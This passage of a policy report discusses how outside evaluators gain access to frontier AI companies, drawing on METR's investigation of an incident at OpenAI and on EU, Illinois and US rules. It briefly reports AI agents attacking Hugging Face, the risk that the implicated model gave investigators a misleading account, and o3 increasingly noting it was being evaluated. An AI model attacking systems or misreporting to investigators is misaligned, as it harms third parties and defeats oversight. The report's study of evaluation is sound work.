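Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did most of the reading. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, or about $22,000 per person per day on site. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the team could process text from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, one search through all 1,300 would take at least 2.7 hours at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one. The team ran twelve such searches, so a developer could have hampered this investigation by restricting the team's use of its models, even if it shared every file.

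The AI agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model gave a misleading account. Using another company's model would reduce that worry, but it would mean sending OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises would avoid both problems if it were capable enough.

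The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased system that accounted for 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, though it could ask for datasets and received several. METR does not list weights or activations among the things it had access to.

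For the main model, the investigators therefore had less than black-box access. They could read its past actions and written reasoning, but they couldn't change the instructions and see whether the agents would still attack. The terms also limited them to seven questions, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

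The investigators wrote part of their first draft on site, and OpenAI sent the text to their outside accounts the next morning. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. The report came out on 26 August, after several rounds of comments and redactions. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

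### What the companies promised and what they have done

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to hosting outside evaluators permanently. According to Charnock and colleagues, the terms give evaluators desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions like those of its internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive information and other parties' secrets, but it could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

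Anthropic has begun to keep its promise. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the consulting company Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a similar permanent team by early December. Its only known embedded assessment is the August investigation, which came before Altman's promise.

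"Employee-like" access can mean very different things depending on the employee. A member of a risk assessment team may work mostly with documents and test results, while a senior alignment researcher may need to read a model's activations or retrain it. Anthropic's promise uses the risk assessment team as its standard. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the employees whose work is most similar to theirs, and they list white-box access to versions of a model saved during training as one possibility. An evaluator who needs activations should therefore get that access in writing.

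### Recommended terms

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents can access, and whether its models pursue goals that their developers didn't intend. The table compares their main recommendations with METR's two engagements.

| Issue | Recommendation | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 |
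|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Three weeks | Six days |
| Access | Equal to that of employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Substantial access to the systems under test | Datasets on request, but not the main model |
| Redaction | Sensitive information only | Some context missing without a note at each gap | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms |
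| Publication | Detailed reports at least every three months | Short post, then findings two months later | One detailed report |
| Response | A named senior executive answers for it, and serious disputes go to the board | No formal procedure described | Planned fixes out of scope |

They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects any others. Where continuous access isn't yet possible, they suggest regular visits that last until the evaluators have answered their questions. A fixed end date would have badly hurt the OpenAI investigation, which had produced only a partial draft and an incomplete set of transcripts after two days.

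The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions for independence. Evaluators should control the text of their reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both large commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenMined and the research nonprofit Transluce have proposed technical priorities and methods for pilots. Charnock and colleagues also cite Transluce on testing whether training rewards a model for exploiting flaws in its grading. Such tests need access to the company's training tasks, which ordinary evaluators never see.

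### Trade secrets learned by accident

An evaluator who sits near engineers may overhear them discussing a new training method unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating evaluators away from unrelated teams, limiting what the evaluators' accounts can open and checking what they take off site. They also propose a cooling-off period. In banking, some senior US examiners must already wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

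A cooling-off period works well for individuals who change jobs, but less well for an organisation that deals with several rivals at once. METR had people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. It sent different people to each, and not all its staff saw Rein's report, so some separation is possible. But an evaluator that keeps its teams too separate can't easily notice when one company has solved a problem that another still has.

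### Control over access and publication

A company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can refuse them data, cut their visit short or never invite them again. It may also invite them only when it expects a good result. In the OpenAI investigation, the company chose the early transcripts and had wide powers to redact. But the investigators could measure how much was missing by checking the transcripts against a separate record, the message board, and OpenAI supplied most of the missing material when they asked. An evaluator with only one source from the developer could not have done this check.

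When a report is redacted, it helps to state whether the missing material affects the conclusions, as METR did in both the OpenAI report and the *Frontier Risk Report*. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement about text they can't see. The rule that Amodei proposed is better than OpenAI's terms because it limits the reasons for a redaction, though "commercially sensitive" could cover a lot. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings and disclose only the purpose and dates of the visit. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the public reports would then leave out the worst results. The paper's final recommendations rightly include guarantees that a developer can't block publication.

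Developers also worry that a court could demand an embedded evaluator's notes, as a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer of such a demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment. Charnock and colleagues accept that some risk will remain, because an assessment that could never embarrass the developer would be worth little.

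### Independence and the shortage of evaluators

People who share an office for months may become reluctant to criticise each other, and an evaluator may also want to be invited back. METR is unusually open about this pressure. Its investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions while drafting and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions. METR was not paid, so a ban on fees would not have removed the pressure.

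Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. Charnock and colleagues add that organisations can rotate their staff or have colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. Such review seems more practical than rotation for now, because a newcomer needs time to learn a company's systems. A consulting company may also have other business with the developers it assesses, and readers need to know if it does.

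Rotation and cooling-off periods worsen the shortage of qualified people. If four companies each hosted a permanent team of three, they would need 12 people, or 24 if each person could spend only every other year inside a company. Anthropic's pilot used one person and OpenAI's used three. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to attract more evaluators over time, and suggest standard contracts and teams drawn from several organisations. In the meantime, embedded work will take people away from testing models before release.

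### Whether employees can speak freely

Employees know things that aren't written down, such as which safeguard they privately distrust. They may tell an evaluator about a concern they haven't raised with their managers. They may also say less when an evaluator is around, or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the evaluator can't see. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers and found them forthcoming.

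An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow them to tell an evaluator has a strong reason to say nothing. The developer could reduce this uncertainty by stating in writing which subjects staff may discuss, through which channels, and who decides in doubtful cases. Charnock and colleagues propose legal protection for evaluators who report serious concerns, but employees who answer evaluators' questions need protection too.

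### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model for its own coding and research well before outsiders test it for release, and it may never release the model. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so no customer could have tested it.

Outside evaluators have already tested internal models through an API, so they don't need to be on site to measure what such a model can do. But the danger also depends on which files, tools and computers the model can reach, and on who checks its work. The developer could copy this environment for remote evaluators, but they would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original, and it would soon be out of date.

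Evaluators may also need access to versions of a model that exist only during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's mentions of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Other warning signs may appear partway through training and no longer be visible by the end, so a test of the finished model would miss them. As an easy first step, an evaluator could send the developer tests to run on saved versions of the model. This is a weak substitute for letting the evaluator run the tests, because the developer would see the questions and report its own results.

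Some of the most important facts about how an AI company uses its models internally can't be worked out from the models' weights, because the evidence is in the company's logs, budgets and daily routines. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these figures.

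## What laws and official commitments require

METR worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to open a model for evaluation and to fine it for refusing. US rules rely on compliance audits and voluntary agreements, and most of them don't define how much access evaluators get.

### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

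Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate these models, which can do many different tasks. The office can evaluate a model when the documents it has received aren't enough to show whether the company is obeying the Act. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from one of the most capable models, especially after the Act's scientific panel has raised an alert.

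*Article 92* lets the European Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its purpose and reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its own tests and safeguards. The article doesn't mention weights, activations or gradients.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills much of this gap. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for:

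- an API or internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the company's employees have, and possibly more

The list doesn't include reading activations, computing gradients or fine-tuning, but anyone who can work with the weights and the code can do all three. The company must also avoid technical or other limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission's decision can set a minimum speed, which would prevent a company from formally complying while making the evaluators' queries extremely slow.

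A developer ordered to give access to its weights might argue that the regulation goes beyond the Act, because implementing rules cannot add essential new powers to a law. The Commission could reply that "further appropriate technical means" is a broad phrase and that source code is only one example. The Commission's argument seems stronger, particularly if the evaluators work on the developer's own machines and take no copy of the weights. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft regulation's access provisions as a clarification of the Act.

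### How the EU rules protect the two secrets

Under the regulation, the Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. But the same logs can help a developer notice that someone is stealing weights. The Commission could therefore have the company stop recording prompts but keep counting the bytes that leave the system.

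The protection for the weights is more general. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, but must first assess whether they have information security procedures. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain those procedures throughout the appointment. The Act's confidentiality rules also apply to them, including the duty to delete data once they no longer need it.

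The regulation does not require a particular security level, an enclave or a secure room for the model. Its provision for viewing material at the Commission's premises concerns confidential documents that a company's outside lawyers and experts may read when the company faces a fine. The Commission could still make a secure room a condition of a particular evaluation, because each decision must specify the conditions of access.

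Finding suitable experts may be difficult. The Commission has to consider whether candidates share owners, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate, and if it did, the Commission would lose many of the people who have already evaluated leading models. Companies can object to an expert but can't veto one.

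### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they are meeting the Act's obligations. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter contains the terms that matter most for external evaluation:

| Subject | What signatories agree to |
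|---|---|
| External tests before release | Qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model or the company searched early and found nobody suitable |
| Access for evaluation teams | Adequate access, including activations, gradients, token scores and written reasoning where appropriate, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
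| Time | Enough to do the work, with at least 20 business days as the guide for most risks and methods |
| Security | Suitable precautions when evaluators use the least-safeguarded version; external evaluators need their own security procedures and must protect confidential information |
| Access after release | Free access for an adequate number of independent evaluators, through an API, on the company's premises, on hardware it provides or by public download |
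| The evaluators' data | No training on their inputs or outputs without their express permission |

The Code is more specific than Article 92 about what an evaluator might need to see, since it mentions activations and gradients. But the words "adequate" and "appropriate" leave the company wide discretion. A company could decide that a question about biological weapons needs only text output, and the Code has no test for settling the matter if an evaluator disagrees. The access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues would give both sides a more definite basis for discussing what access is needed.

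After release, an API is explicitly one of the acceptable routes. An evaluator who wants activations therefore has a better case before release.

Signatories also agree to protect unreleased weights from outside attackers and insiders. The Code doesn't explain how to reconcile this with giving outside evaluators deep access, and it doesn't require any of the methods described in earlier sections.

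### Audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the laws in California and New York, which require companies to publish and report information but not to hire an auditor. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It starts on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect.

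The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers topics such as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the internal use of its models. An auditor could check many of these promises by reading documents and interviewing staff, without access to a model. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions requirements for the auditor's access, but it does not mention weights, activations or secure facilities.

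A compliance audit may therefore check only what the company itself has promised. If a company commits in its framework to having outsiders fine-tune each new model to look for hidden abilities, the auditor can ask for proof that they did. But a company that promises only API tests could pass the audit without anyone outside having studied the model's internals.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also relies on auditors. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027,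 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

The deadlines require each company to hire an auditor but don't specify a level of access or a date for finishing the work. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract for a review of its paperwork. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's message to the companies partly as "police yourselves". The administration has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

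### Government evaluators inside companies

The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations (SAFE) AI Act would go much further. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a draft text on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations.

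Under the SAFE draft, models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations. Neither account mentions weights, activations or secure facilities, so it is unclear how deep evaluators' access would be.

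If Congress passed the draft bill, emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. If it passed on 1 July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, a year after the first audits become due in Illinois.

### How government institutes get access now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have no legal power to demand access to the leading models they test, so they negotiate with each company. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered access to major new models before and after release.

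President Trump added a more general arrangement in June 2026 with an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that officials went through the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release, under terms that include confidentiality. The full 30 days contain about 21 business days, just enough to meet the Code's guide of 20 business days, but the framework also allows a company to submit its model only a week before release.

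Companies have several reasons to agree to the reviews. The institutes have expertise that a company may lack, as well as access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Refusing could also damage relations with a government that might regulate or buy the company's products. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. This suggests that the reviews may be less optional than they look.

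Voluntary access can go beyond an ordinary API. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with fewer restrictions, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. None of this involved handing over weights. But each company decides what to offer and when, which is why AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When a developer offers only an API

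Suppose Clara, the evaluator in the secure-room example, wants to fine-tune a model to find out whether it has hidden knowledge about making toxins. The developer gives her an API that returns only text and says this is enough.

If Clara works for the Commission, the Commission can adopt a decision demanding deeper access. It has to explain why the API isn't enough, and it could cite Che and colleagues' finding that tampering with a model can bring out hazardous knowledge that prompting misses. The decision could require the developer to let Clara fine-tune a copy of the model on the developer's servers by a fixed date.

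If the developer still refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. In urgent cases the Commission can also temporarily keep the model off the market if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but normally has to comply in the meantime.

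Clara has much less power if the developer hired her to meet its promises under the Code. She can state in her report that the access was too shallow to answer the question. The developer has to tell the AI Office what access its evaluators had, and the office can then decide whether to use Article 92.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Internals, weights or secure facilities | What can happen after an API-only offer |
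|---|---|---|---|
| Article 92 and its regulation | In force | The regulation names weights and employee-level access, but no secure facility for the model | A binding decision, then a fine |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | Names activations, gradients and on-site access; leaves "adequate" undefined | The evaluator reports the gap, and the AI Office can use Article 92 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The bill summary mentions access but gives no depth | The state attorney general can act if the company has broken the law |
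| White House accord | Voluntary | The published deadlines mention none of them | The auditor can object or resign |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Puts evaluators inside companies; the published summaries give no depth | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous |
| UK and US testing agreements | Voluntary | Depends on the agreement | The institute can negotiate or decline to test |

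Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just at the $500 million threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. For the largest developers it would be negligible, so the publicity around a bad audit may deter them more than the penalty.

### Who pays if the weights leak

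The EU regulation has no clause on liability for leaked weights. If an expert's security lapses, the Commission can end the appointment, but this doesn't compensate the developer. The Commission appoints the expert, so the developer may also have no contract with that person to rely on.

The developer could sue the EU itself, because the EU treaties make it responsible for damage that its institutions or staff cause in their work. The developer would have to prove that a serious breach of a legal duty caused it a loss. Stanley Adams, a former employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, partly won such a claim against the Commission in 1985. He had secretly given the Commission documents about the company, and the Commission later let the company see material that helped identify him. The European Court of Justice held the Commission liable for only half of the damage, because Adams had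 also been careless. A court might likewise reduce the compensation of a developer that set up the evaluators' accounts badly.

If a thief stole the weights from the developer's own servers during an evaluation that played no part in the theft, the developer would probably bear the loss. It might also have breached the AI Act, which requires companies to protect their most capable models and the buildings and machines that house them. Signatories of the Code must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

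In the United States, the contract between a developer and its auditor would normally determine who pays if the model's weights leaked. A contract can make the auditor liable for careless handling, but a small nonprofit with $5 million of insurance couldn't cover the loss of a model that cost $100 million to train. A federal official evaluating the model could go to prison for up to a year for deliberately disclosing trade secrets. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. The ruling concerned disclosure by the government itself, so it would help a developer less if hackers stole the weights from a government evaluator.

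Stolen weights could also harm other people, for instance if criminals used the model for cyberattacks. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but Hashim and colleagues' summary doesn't address stolen copies.

All of these claims depend on showing where the leak began. A developer may be unable to do this if the Commission made it switch off its logs, and an evaluator may be unable to prove its innocence if the developer kept the only copy of the logs. Having a neutral administrator keep them, as in the secure room, would help with both problems.
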